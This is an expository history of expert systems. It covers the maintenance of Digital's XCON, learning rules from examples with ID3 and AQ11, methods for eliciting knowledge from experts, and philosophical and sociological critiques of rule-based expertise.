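*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is 3,100 rules a year, or about 12 per working day, assuming 250 working days and one change per rule. In the summer of 1979, when McDermott was adding exceptions as fast as he could get them from the experts, R1 had gained about five rules per working day. Changing a rule may take less work than writing a new one, but Digital had to keep up the faster pace indefinitely.

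Most of this work would have been necessary even if the experts had told McDermott everything in 1979, because Digital kept introducing new products. Bench-Capon and Coenen, who worked on maintenance tools for legal systems, argue that knowledge bases generally need maintenance mainly because the world they describe changes, whereas programmers maintain conventional software mainly to correct or improve it. In law, a court decision can change the required knowledge overnight.

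The rules had also become harder to change. In 1980 McDermott had found that a new rule rarely had bad side effects and that these usually stayed within one subtask. But he had also noticed that adding rules one at a time made the knowledge base convoluted, and he expected that R1 would need rewriting more than once. Because OPS4 gave priority to special cases, a maintainer could add an exception without editing the ordinary rule, but nobody could tell from a rule alone whether a more specific one would override it. The maintainer had to know the neighbouring rules, and their number grew every year.

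Few other projects had reached this stage. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) describe their system as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to go into operation. It translated astronomers' proposals into the details needed for scheduling. Projects that ended as research prototypes never encountered the full problem, which helps to explain why early discussions of the bottleneck concentrated on getting knowledge out of experts.

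### RIME and PROSE

Digital responded with RIME, a new rule-based language designed to make maintenance easier, and its engineers began using it to write a successor called XCON-in-RIME. The R1 project also developed ways to divide its rules into modules, so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. Soloway and colleagues assessed whether XCON-in-RIME could be easier to maintain than XCON, whose performance they considered satisfactory. Because the new version was still being written, they could evaluate only its potential, not how easy it would be to maintain after years of changes. McDermott's group later turned to tools for collecting knowledge, and in 1988 Judith Bachant, who had co-written the assessment, presented RIME as an early step towards such a tool.

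AT&T Network Systems, which made telephone equipment, tried a different way of representing the knowledge in its system, PROSE. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, a 1993 paper by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, describes the system. They cite Digital's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of R1's product knowledge changed each year, and found that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast. The knowledge engineers could not control when these changes came, and a program that could not handle a new product was of little use to the people selling it.

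PROSE's knowledge base consists mainly of descriptions of products, written in a language called C-Classic. For example, one type of equipment shelf has seven slots, which it shares between packs that carry signals and packs that monitor them. PROSE represents this limit as

signal packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

If an engineer chooses two monitoring packs, C-Classic limits the shelf to five signal packs. If the engineer then asks for six, C-Classic detects the contradiction. R1's power-supply rule performs an action at one stage of the work, but this formula only describes a valid shelf, so PROSE can use it both to build a configuration and to check one that a customer has drawn up.

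The search procedure is in a separate program. To find the cheapest arrangement, for instance, PROSE's pricing program looks for one that needs a single frame of equipment, then one that needs two, and so on. This takes more search than R1 usually needed, but the product descriptions do not have to specify the order of the steps. When AT&T made extensive changes to one product soon after PROSE's release, the developers changed only the knowledge base, and the programs for pricing, engineering and customer service all used the new version.

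C-Classic also checks the descriptions for consistency when it loads them, which catches many errors before anyone uses the system. It cannot catch an error that is consistent with everything else, such as the wrong number of slots for a shelf. Product experts went through the descriptions with the developers and often corrected misunderstandings. Wright and colleagues found that experts could follow C-Classic with a little help, but they could not yet update the knowledge base themselves.

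These results come from PROSE's developers, who give no figures comparing the time a change took with the time for a similar change in R1. AT&T also needed much less elicitation than McDermott had done at Digital, because its engineering drawings already specified which configurations were acceptable. Wright and colleagues still found the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" especially meaningful for configuration programs. Their main difficulty was keeping the knowledge current. Before PROSE, employees had copied information from the drawings into ordering guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which often went out of date.

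### Savings and costs

By 1986, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, R1 had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and "was reckoned" to be saving Digital $25 million a year. The page does not identify who made the estimate or what they counted as a saving, so the figure is weak evidence of the exact amount.

Even so, maintenance would have had to be very expensive to cancel out that saving. If Digital had employed 50 people to maintain R1, about four times as many as in 1980, at $100,000 each per year, the total would have been $5 million a year, a fifth of the claimed saving. Even if the real saving was only half as large as claimed, R1 would have saved more than it cost.

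Digital could spread this cost over thousands of similar orders a year, and it already employed the engineers who knew about each new product. Companies that later bought expert systems for smaller tasks also had to keep their rules up to date, but had less to gain from it.

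## Learning rules from examples instead of from experts, 1978–1990

The experts who worked on DENDRAL, MYCIN and R1 found it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general rule, so the teams on those projects used cases to prompt the experts for better rules. In the 1970s a few researchers began to suggest asking experts only for judgements and having a program derive the rules. This technique, called rule induction, works from recorded cases with known answers. Meta-DENDRAL had already worked this way, but only on mass spectra, whereas the new programs could take cases from any subject.

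The main advocates were Ryszard Michalski at the University of Illinois, Donald Michie at Edinburgh and the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan. In 1978 Michie taught a course at Stanford and set the class a chess problem that he thought too complex to program by ordinary means. In an endgame of king and rook against king and knight, the program had to recognise positions in which the knight's side could not avoid losing the knight or the game on the next move. Quinlan, who was visiting Stanford, tried it too. As a student in the 1960s he had helped the psychologist Earl Hunt with a program that learned to classify things. By the end of term he had extended Hunt's method to solve the chess problem, and he called the new version ID3.

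### Michie's case for examples

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, pointed out that experts seldom teach apprentices by reciting rules and mostly take them through a carefully graded series of examples. A program that could learn the same way would avoid what he called the "Feigenbaum bottleneck". The way apprentices learn supports this proposal better than it supports Feigenbaum's faith in patient interviewing. But a program starts with only the descriptions people give it, without an apprentice's broad knowledge of the world.

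Michie also thought that interviews would fail most often where people most wanted expert systems. He reported from his laboratory's research that the more complex a skill was, the less fully experts could explain it, though he gave no figures. His laboratory now built expert systems only from examples.

Quinlan (1986) argued in *Induction of Decision Trees* that interviews were too slow. They typically produced a few rules per person per day, and a complex task might need hundreds or thousands.

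### Soybean diseases in Illinois

The best-known evidence for induction came from a study that Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published in 1980, in which a program called AQ11 learned to diagnose 15 soybean diseases. Each case consisted of values for 35 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall, the condition of the leaves and the colour of any stem lesions. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues explain that they wanted descriptors a grower could report without special training or a microscope.

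AQ11 derived its rules from 290 cases that plant pathologists had diagnosed. The researchers wrote a second set from the pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnosed diseases, and tested both sets on 340 other cases.

The pathologists' descriptions did not fit plain if-then rules, so the researchers extended the notation. Each of the expert's rules had a group of significant conditions, worth 80 per cent of its score, and could have a group of confirmatory ones, worth 20 per cent. The program averaged the conditions within each group. It then named the disease with the highest score and listed any others within 0.2 of it as alternatives.

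| Result on 340 cases | Expert's rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere in the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

### How fair the comparison was

The study used the pathologists' diagnoses as the correct answers, so it measured how well two sets of rules reproduced expert judgement and did not test the pathologists themselves. The result fits Michie's claim that experts can judge cases better than they can explain their judgements, but it is not evidence that the program could diagnose soybean diseases better than the pathologists.

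The expert's rules almost always listed the right disease but often failed to rank it first, and the scoring may have been partly to blame. In an example that Michalski and colleagues work through, a plant has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves, which fits powdery mildew. The rule for downy mildew asks for mildew on the lower surface. But this is only one of its seven significant conditions, and the plant meets the other six. It also meets one of the two confirmatory conditions, so downy mildew scores

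0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.79

The program lists both powdery mildew, which scores 0.9, and downy mildew. In the downy mildew rule, averaging gave the side of the leaf no more weight than the rainfall. This weakness came from how the researchers encoded the knowledge, so a better interview would not have fixed it. They did try several scoring methods and chose the one that worked best for each set of rules.

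The expert's rules were also something like a first draft, whereas AQ11 derived its rules from 290 cases. Michie gives figures from a different version of the study, with 19 diseases and 376 test cases. In his account, the rules of Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, were 83 per cent accurate at first and 93 per cent accurate after he revised them, while the induced rules scored over 99 per cent. Revision closed more than half of the gap, although the 93 per cent may overstate the revised rules' accuracy if Jacobsen had already seen the test cases when he revised them. He later used the induced rules as his own reference material.

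AQ11 had another advantage, because the test included only diseases from its training examples. One of its rules diagnoses purple seed stain if the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size, whether or not the seeds are purple. This rule presumably worked because no other disease in the collection matched that description, but a disease from outside the collection might.

The materials also contained some mistakes. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham could not reproduce the results for the expert's rules from a public copy of the data. Her notes, which Bloedorn (1992) passed on to the keepers of that copy in *Soybean data explanation*, describe two suspicious rules. The expert's rule for one root disease required low rainfall, but all ten test cases had high rainfall, so somebody had probably reversed a sign. For a leaf disease, the expert's rule required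 normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low. Four of the ten cases had low rainfall in the public copy, but none did in another file from Michalski's group. These errors could have affected at most 14 of the 340 cases, or about 4 per cent, which is much smaller than the gap of 26 percentage points in first choices.

A more basic objection is that AQ11 learned from background knowledge obtained from experts as well as from cases, as Ben-David and Mandel (1995) note in *Classification Accuracy*. The AQ11 study therefore compared interviews with a mixture of interviews and induction. The mixture clearly did better on this collection of diseases, but the size of its lead is a poor guide to how well induction would do elsewhere.

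### How ID3 chooses its questions

ID3 produces a decision tree, which is a set of questions arranged so that each answer leads either to another question or to a classification. Every path through the tree to a classification is an if-then rule. Many different trees usually fit the same cases, and ID3 searches for a small one by putting the most informative question first.

Quinlan illustrates this with 14 Saturday mornings, some of them suitable for an unspecified activity. They appear here in order of outlook.

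| Outlook | Temperature | Humidity | Windy | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Hot | High | No | No |
| Sunny | Hot | High | Yes | No |
| Sunny | Mild | High | No | No |
| Sunny | Cool | Normal | No | Yes |
| Sunny | Mild | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Overcast | Hot | High | No | Yes |
| Overcast | Cool | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Overcast | Mild | High | Yes | Yes |
| Overcast | Hot | Normal | No | Yes |
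| Rain | Mild | High | No | Yes |
| Rain | Cool | Normal | No | Yes |
| Rain | Mild | Normal | No | Yes |
| Rain | Cool | Normal | Yes | No |
| Rain | Mild | High | Yes | No |

Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone asks a question. If a proportion p of the cases are suitable and a proportion q are not, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when all the cases have the same answer and 1 when they divide equally. Nine of the 14 mornings are suitable and five are not, so the entropy is

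−(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) = 0.940 bits

Now suppose the first question is about the outlook. Two of the five sunny mornings are suitable, which gives that group an entropy of 0.971. Three of the five rainy mornings are suitable, which gives the same figure. All four overcast mornings are suitable, so their entropy is 0. The average, weighted by the number of mornings in each group, is

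(5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694 bits

Information gain is the amount by which testing an attribute reduces the entropy. For outlook it is 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits, compared with 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature. ID3 therefore tests outlook first.

It then repeats the procedure within each group. The overcast mornings need no further questions. Humidity separates the good sunny mornings from the bad ones, and wind separates the good rainy mornings from the bad ones. The finished tree is equivalent to five rules and does not use temperature.

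ID3 evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss a smaller tree, but it is fast. For a large collection, it builds a tree from a random sample and tests it on the remaining cases. It then adds some of the misclassified cases to the sample and builds a new tree. Quinlan reports that this produced correct trees within a few rounds for collections of up to 30,000 cases.

Information gain can also mislead by favoring questions with many possible answers. If the table had a column for the date, asking for the date would put each morning in its own group and gain the full 0.940 bits, but the answer would be useless for predicting next Saturday. A milder version of this problem arose in medicine, where the method chose the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, over attributes that specialists considered more relevant. Ivan Bratko's group in Yugoslavia responded by allowing only questions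 with two possible answers.

Errors in the records also caused difficulty. If someone had wrongly marked the first overcast morning in the table as unsuitable, ID3 would have needed a tree 50% larger to account for it. Quinlan therefore used a statistical test that rejected a question unless its apparent gain was very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Credit decisions at American Express

By the mid-1980s companies could buy induction programs for personal computers. One of these, Expert-Ease, used an extension of ID3 that could handle numbers as well as categories. *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (Langley and Simon, 1995) describes several industrial projects, including one that Michie and colleagues carried out for American Express in Britain.

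The company already used a statistical formula to accept or reject most credit applicants. It referred the borderline cases, between 10 and 15 per cent of the total, to loan officers, who were right at most half the time about who would default. Michie's team started with 1,014 past cases and 18 attributes, such as the applicant's age and years with an employer. In less than a week, they produced a tree with about 20 nodes that used ten of the attributes. If each question had two possible answers, the tree is equivalent to between ten and twenty-odd rules.

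The tree predicted correctly for 70 per cent of borderline applicants. The company put it into use without further development, and liked being able to give applicants the reasons for a decision. The correct answers came from what borrowers had done, not from the loan officers, whose expertise was evidently poor, so the tree could improve on the officers' decisions in a way that rules from an interview probably could not.

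### What people still had to supply

Somebody had chosen those 18 attributes, and Bloomfield shows why the choice matters in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*. He gave Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, labelled by whether they lay on the line X = Y. A person would see the rule at once, but the program could test X and Y only separately, so it divided the graph into rectangular patches. Bratko and Michie reply in *Some comments on rule induction* that an attribute for whether X equals Y would have solved the problem, and that rules written by hand also depend on the available vocabulary. They are right, but a person still has to think of the attribute.

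Bratko and Michie add that induction helps experts notice missing attributes. If two cases have identical descriptions but different answers, the description must lack something or contain an error. Bloomfield's ten points contain no such contradiction, so nothing would have alerted the user. Astronomers faced this problem in practice in the 1990s, when a tree for classifying faint objects in the sky performed poorly. According to Langley and Simon, its accuracy rose to 94 per cent after the astronomers helped to devise better attributes.

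Bloomfield asked why experts who could not explain their knowledge should be able to choose a set of examples that covered it. Bratko and Michie replied that experts' ability to supply good examples was "a regular empirical finding", and cited the soybean study. They disclosed in the article that Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease. Using old records avoids relying on experts to choose examples, but the records may omit rare cases, which had accounted for much of the work on R1.

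Finally, someone had to judge whether the rules made sense. For a harder version of the chess problem, ID3 built a fast and accurate tree that a chess master could not understand at all. Michie considered this dangerous in applications such as nuclear power stations. His group divided a large problem into small ones and induced a simple rule for each. WILLARD, a program for forecasting severe thunderstorms, had thirty such modules, built from about 140 examples, and could explain its reasoning. But this approach gave people the new task of dividing up the problem, which required some understanding of the subject.

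### Whether cases were cheaper than rules

Advocates of induction could accept all of this and still argue that these tasks took less time than writing rules. The chess problem is their most dramatic example. ID3 built its tree in 34 seconds of computer time, while Quinlan took months to write an equally accurate program by hand. But the 34 seconds exclude the work of choosing the 49 attributes, which Michie acknowledged took a lot of human effort.

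Ben-David and Mandel measured people's time more directly. They asked business students to grade about a hundred imaginary lecturers from four ratings, such as teaching method and attitude to students, and then to write rules describing how they had graded. Most students finished the grading in under 20 minutes, but most of those who wrote rules took over an hour. Of the 39 who did the grading, only 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction.

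For those 14, a neural network trained on 70 per cent of each student's grades predicted the rest with a mean squared error of 0.319, compared with 1.269 for the student's own rules. The students were not experts, and they had no chance to revise their rules after seeing mistakes. The experiment supports the claim that judging is quicker than writing rules, but it leaves out a major part of the work of induction, choosing the attributes, because the researchers had picked all four in advance.

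In industry, some projects tried both methods on the same task. At Enichem, an Italian chemical company, researchers interviewed an expert to build a system for diagnosing faults in motor pumps, then induced new rules from 209 cases he had labelled. The new rules were more accurate and replaced the old ones, although the induction program also used causal knowledge the expert had given the researchers. At a steelworks in Jesenice, Slovenia, induction from a chemist's decisions produced a usable system for monitoring the oil and water emulsion that cooled the rolling mill, after interviews with him had failed to do so.

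The Jesenice tree later stopped working well because the factory changed its emulsion and supplier. Induction makes such changes easier to handle if new cases come with known answers. Westinghouse used induction to improve its production of nuclear fuel pellets. The factory could find out which batches were good, and an engineer reran the program as the data accumulated. At Jesenice the answers had come from the chemist, so a new tree would have required more of his time.

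## Methods for drawing out expert knowledge, and their critics, 1983–1993

Rule induction let experts label cases instead of stating rules, but someone still had to find out which attributes the experts considered important, so most projects kept interviewing them. In the 1980s psychologists began to study why these interviews went badly and to compare interview methods. Critics from outside the field doubted that interviews could ever capture what experts know.

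### Why experts misreport what they do

Gaines's *Designing Expert Systems for Usability* lists eight obstacles to drawing out an expert's knowledge. Some are familiar from the early projects, such as experts who cannot put a skill into words or who leave out conditions they take for granted. Others are harder to detect, because the expert answers fluently and the knowledge engineer cannot tell from the interview that the answer is wrong. An expert's success may depend on features of the situation that she does not control. Some of her habits may be superstitions, picked up because they happened to come before a good result. She may also sincerely describe a procedure she does not follow.

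The best-known evidence for this comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, they asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for a reason, they offer a plausible theory of why someone might have made that choice.

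Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought this conclusion too sweeping. In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), they distinguished between reporting a thought and explaining a decision. People can report what they are attending to while they work, because it is in short-term memory. If someone later asks them why they did something, they have to reconstruct the reason and may get it wrong. The people choosing stockings had to explain the effect of something they had probably never attended to. Ericsson and Simon accepted that even a report made at the time will miss steps that practice has made automatic, because those steps no longer pass through short-term memory.

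Both positions imply that an engineer should be wary of asking an experienced grower why she thinks a plant is overwatered, but Ericsson and Simon would have him record what she says while she examines the plant and work out the rules himself. If she remarks that the pot is heavy, he learns something she might have left out of an explanation.

In a 1987 article on extracting experts' knowledge, Robert Hoffman, another psychologist, compared methods by the number of informative statements they produced per minute. He recommended changing the expert's usual task by withholding some information or limiting the time, and collecting unusually difficult cases. Experts handle routine cases with little conscious reasoning, but a hard case can make them reason deliberately, in steps they can report.

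Experts also had social reasons for giving incomplete or misleading answers. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff writes that people describe their decisions as a neat series of logical steps out of convention, "a courtesy unconnected with reality". General practitioners with a full waiting room, for example, seem to reach a diagnosis quickly from a few signs, then check it against the other symptoms. D'Agapeyeff suspects that most experts work this way but are reluctant at first to admit it.

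Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, adds that experts mostly talk to people who already share much of their knowledge, whereas a new program has none. Experts' incentives had also changed. Experts on academic systems belonged to the research team and received credit in its papers. Companies often wanted a system that would at least partly replace the expert, so they were asking employees to help with something that threatened their jobs or standing.

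Many engineers avoided disagreements between experts, which had been common among MYCIN's judges, by working with only one expert. According to D'Agapeyeff, they had almost no experience to justify this. Some later projects asked groups of computer help-desk staff to review a draft knowledge base together, and found that the discussions improved the rules and were popular with the staff. The staff may have found their differences easier to settle because they were discussing particular rules in a context they all knew.

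### Interviews, thinking aloud and card sorts

In a structured interview, the engineer prepares the topics and uses set follow-up questions. If the grower says she would repot a plant, he asks why she would do it, when she would not, and what she would do if she had no larger pot. Her answers supply the conditions and exceptions that a rule needs. The method is easy to arrange, but it mostly collects explanations, which Nisbett and Wilson had shown to be unreliable.

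Protocol analysis follows Ericsson and Simon's approach. The expert thinks aloud while working on a real or realistic case, and the engineer records and transcribes what she says. The transcript shows the order in which she considers things, which she might not remember correctly later. But it covers only the cases she works on, and the engineer has to turn broken sentences and half-finished thoughts into rules.

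In a card sort, the engineer writes each item, such as a houseplant problem, on its own card. The expert sorts the cards into piles and explains what the piles mean, then sorts the cards again in a different way, until she runs out of distinctions. A grower might sort first by the look of the leaves and then by how urgently the plant needs attention. In laddering, a related technique, the engineer builds a hierarchy by asking the expert for examples of each category and for the differences between them.

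Some engineers also used a form of twenty questions, in which the engineer thinks of a case and the expert asks for the facts she needs to solve it. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues used this method to study lighting for industrial inspection, and inferred rules from the expert's questions. They had two engineers derive rules independently from each transcript, because different engineers might draw different rules from the same words.

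### How a repertory grid produces rules

The repertory grid comes from the American psychologist George Kelly, who published his personal construct theory in 1955. Kelly thought that people make sense of the world through their own contrasts, such as well-behaved versus naughty. A grid records the contrasts a person uses and how each applies to a set of items. In 1980 Mildred Shaw and Brian Gaines suggested using grids to elicit expert knowledge. John Boose of Boeing developed the idea in a program called the Expertise Transfer System (ETS).

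Suppose the grower wants to record how she tells four problems apart: overwatering, drought, spider mites and too little light. The program names overwatering, drought and mites, and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. She answers that overwatering and drought make the leaves limp, while mites leave them fairly firm. The program turns this contrast into a scale from 1 (limp) to 5 (firm), and she rates all four problems on it. Next it names drought, mites and too little light. She answers that only mites make the leaves speckled, which gives a second scale.

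Overwatering and drought now have identical ratings. A grid program can detect this by calculating how closely two items match:

match = 1 − (sum of the differences between their ratings) / (4 × number of contrasts)

The result is 1, a perfect match, so the program asks how she distinguishes the two. She answers that she lifts the pot, which is heavy if the plant has had too much water and light if it has had too little. The finished grid has three contrasts:

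| Contrast | Overwatering | Drought | Spider mites | Too little light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limp leaves (1) to firm leaves (5) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Speckled leaves (1) to unmarked leaves (5) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Heavy pot (1) to light pot (5) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Overwatering and drought now differ by 4 points out of a possible 12, so their match falls to 0.67.

ETS converted ratings into rules with certainty factors. As a simplified version, suppose that a rating at either end of a scale gives a certainty of 0.4, a rating one step from the end gives 0.2, and a rating in the middle gives no rule. The grid then produces these rules about limp leaves and heavy pots:

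- If the leaves are limp, the problem is overwatering (0.4).
- If the leaves are limp, the problem is drought (0.4).
- If the pot is heavy, the problem is overwatering (0.4).
- If the pot is heavy, the problem is too little light (0.2).

For a plant with limp leaves and a heavy pot, MYCIN's formula gives overwatering a certainty of 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64. Drought gets 0.4 and too little light gets 0.2, so overwatering ranks first.

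The program also looked for connections between contrasts. In this grid, both problems that make the leaves limp also leave them unmarked, which suggests that limp leaves are never speckled. This rule is wrong, because a bad infestation of mites can make speckled leaves limp too. The grower has to notice the error and add severe infestation as a fifth item. With so few items, many apparent connections will be coincidences.

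Boose (1984) reports in *Personal Construct Theory and the Transfer of Human Expertise* that ETS could interview an expert without a team of knowledge engineers and produce a first prototype in about two hours. The prototypes ran on OPS5 or an extended version of EMYCIN. The program's main contribution was to organise the questions and calculations, and Boose's later book, *Expertise transfer for expert system design*, explains that the same procedures work with paper and pencil.

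The first version of ETS handled only what Boose calls analysis problems, such as diagnosis, in which the expert can list the possible answers in advance. It would not have suited R1's task, because nobody could list and rate all the ways of assembling a computer. A two-hour prototype would also still lack most of the exceptions, as R1's prototype had.

### What the comparisons found

Knowledge engineers had little evidence about which technique to use until Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and others at the University of Nottingham ran a series of experiments in the late 1980s. *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) describes the design, in which each participant did either an interview or a protocol analysis, then either a card sort or laddering. The researchers repeated this design with 32 geology students identifying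 igneous rocks, 32 geography students identifying glacial features, and 16 archaeologists, half of them specialists in flint tools and half in pottery.

The researchers rewrote the results of every session as if-then statements in plain English, counted the conditions, and divided that number by the total time spent on the session and the rewriting. The rewriting time can change which method is more efficient by this measure. In an invented example, a half-hour of thinking aloud yields 60 conditions but takes 90 minutes to rewrite, a rate of 0.5 conditions per minute. A half-hour card sort yields 40 conditions and takes 20 minutes to rewrite, a rate of 0.8. The card sort is more efficient, although it yields a third fewer conditions.

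Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, found that protocol analysis, which records experts thinking aloud, was the least efficient of the four techniques despite its popularity. It was also inefficient in the experiments with students. Card sorting and laddering did well, and tended to bring out different knowledge from interviews and protocol analysis. However, protocol analysis eventually captured a lot, including some things that the other techniques had difficulty capturing. The results therefore support combining techniques more than abandoning protocol analysis.

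The experiments with students also showed how much a single person leaves out. Their teachers could supply a standard body of knowledge for comparison, which is rarely possible with real experts. Together the geology students covered the subject well, but each covered only about 30 per cent of it. The students misidentified very few rocks while thinking aloud, so Shadbolt and Burton concluded that the sessions had failed to reveal much of the reasoning the students must have used. But the students may have identified the rocks without knowing everything in their teachers' standard, in which case the 30 per cent figure exaggerates how much they left unsaid.

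The researchers also put people who knew nothing about a subject through the same process, and they produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. An engineer new to a field therefore cannot judge a set of rules by whether it sounds reasonable, and has to test it on cases with known answers.

The comparison has several limitations:

- Counting conditions gives a trivial one the same weight as one that decides the case. Shadbolt and colleagues note that a different notation and measure might have produced very different results.
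- The times exclude preparation, such as learning enough about the subject to choose the cards.
- Most of the tasks involved identifying or diagnosing something, which suits card sorts. The results may not apply to design or planning.
- Some findings did not hold up. The 1990 study found that showing experts the rules from an earlier session affected how much they produced, but a later one with 24 experts found no effect.

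Differences between experts mattered too. Introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules. People who did poorly on a test of finding shapes hidden among other shapes seemed to have trouble with laddering, which requires them to picture a hierarchy. These results fit *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of acquisition methods, which concluded that no technique is always best and that the choice should depend on the subject, the task, the expert and the engineer.

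Automating the techniques brought no obvious gain either. In two of the Nottingham studies, computer versions of sorting and laddering did no better than pen and paper. Later programs may have done better than these early ones, but the result suggests that the questions mattered more than the software.

### Whether experts follow rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that better questions would not help, because only beginners follow rules. In their account, a learner driver changes gear at a set speed, and with practice starts to notice things the rule does not mention, such as the sound of the engine. An experienced driver simply sees what to do, because the situation resembles many earlier ones.

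The Dreyfuses argued that if an engineer insists on rules, the expert will go back to the ones she learned as a beginner, and that a program built from them may be competent but will not perform like an expert. They supported this account with an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Although the sums left him little capacity for conscious analysis, he still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

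Shaw and Gaines, in *Expertise and expert systems*, connect the argument with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that any course of action can be made to fit a rule under some interpretation. So a rule can match an expert's decisions even if she used a different rule or none. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, came to a similar view, writing in 1989 that people generate behaviour on the spot and do not apply rules stored in the brain.

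Kaplan's games show that expert play does not require much conscious reasoning. But they do not show what happened unconsciously, and a program could reach an expert's conclusions by a different method. The claim that matters most for expert systems is that rules cannot match expert performance, and existing programs offer a test of it.

The evidence for the Dreyfuses' claim that rules fall short of expertise is mixed. MYCIN's treatments for meningitis were rated at least as highly as specialists' treatments, which counts against the claim, although everyone worked from written summaries. R1 also performed very well, but its task involved checking many combinations of parts, which people were not especially good at. INTERNIST fits the claim better. In a 1982 evaluation on difficult published cases, it found 25 of 43 diagnoses, while hospital clinicians found 28 and the experts who had discussed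 the cases found 35. The Dreyfuses seem to have been right that rules often fall short of expertise in broad fields, but wrong if they meant that this must happen in every task that calls for judgement.

Shaw and Gaines mention a later success at the drug company Eli Lilly, where an expert system monitored fermentation. Within a few weeks, the expert was satisfied that it reliably reached the conclusions he would have reached from the same data. It took over that part of his job and saved him 40 hours a month. This is one expert's judgement of one system, but it shows that a program can be useful without thinking like the expert, as long as it reaches the same answers from the same data.

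Shaw and Gaines accept much of the criticism and blame the theory of mind behind rule-based systems. In Kelly's psychology, people act on the contrasts they perceive, and rules are only an observer's description of the result. Their program, WebGrid, therefore stores cases and contrasts, and generates rules only when a user asks for them. If it gets a test case wrong, the expert corrects the answer and adds the case to the grid. This avoids treating the rules as the expertise, but it doesn't fully answer the Dreyfuses' objection. The expert still has to name the contrasts, and the Dreyfuses think she recognises that two situations are alike without being able to list the similarities.

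### Knowledge that depends on other people

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, objected that expertise belongs to a community as much as to any one expert. In the early 1970s he had studied scientists trying to build a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded from written instructions alone, and they needed contact with people who already had a working laser. The length of one electrical lead turned out to be critical, although some people with working lasers had not realised it. Gaines cites Collins for the point that experts may leave something out because they do not know it matters, and not only because they cannot express it.

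In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins argued that people learn what counts as doing something correctly by taking part in a shared practice. A program does not take part, so it cannot learn this or keep up when the practice changes. He thought programs could still be useful because their users supply what is missing. If a pocket calculator shows 6.9999999, a person reads it as 7, often without noticing the correction. Programs also do well at actions that people choose to perform the same way every time.

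A rule from one of D'Agapeyeff's examples, a system intended to alert schoolteachers to physical abuse, illustrates the argument. Under this rule, the system advises contacting social services if a suspicious condition recurs, the child's account is implausible, and there is a pattern of bruises on the inside of the limbs. The program can combine these conditions, but it depends on a teacher to judge whether the child's account is plausible. That judgment requires knowledge of children and families that nobody has written into the rules.

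The successful systems described earlier mostly fit Collins's account. An instrument supplied PUFF's main measurements, and R1 worked with parts from a catalogue. MYCIN relied on a doctor to judge how likely it was that an infection had entered through the gut. The Eli Lilly system is also compatible with his view, since it worked from a defined set of data on an industrial process.

Knowledge engineers could reply that most of their systems were meant to advise people and did not have to work without human help. Engineers could also capture some unofficial practice. D'Agapeyeff describes a program for a financial institution that dealt with the estates of people who had died. The law allowed simpler procedures for estates under £5,000. An expert would also use them for an estate of £5,200, because the institution's existing safeguards made the small difference unimportant. An engineer can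 put this tolerance into a rule once the expert has mentioned it. But somebody has to decide where the tolerance ends and revise the rule if the institution becomes stricter, so the program still depends on people who take part in the practice.

### Knowledge as something to extract

The American anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the engineers. She began fieldwork in expert-system laboratories in the second half of the 1980s and reported her findings in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). The engineers talked about extracting knowledge from an expert's head, as if it stayed the same when they moved it into a program. They usually interviewed one expert and seldom watched people at work. They also tended to treat experts' accounts of their work as accurate, although anthropologists expect what people say they do to differ from what they actually do.

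Forsythe argued that this approach left out much of the social and practical knowledge that people use at work, such as whom to consult and when to depart from an official procedure. The engineers also had to select and interpret what they heard, and unknowingly filled the gaps with their own assumptions. She thought this helped explain why expert systems could fail abruptly on cases slightly outside their usual range.

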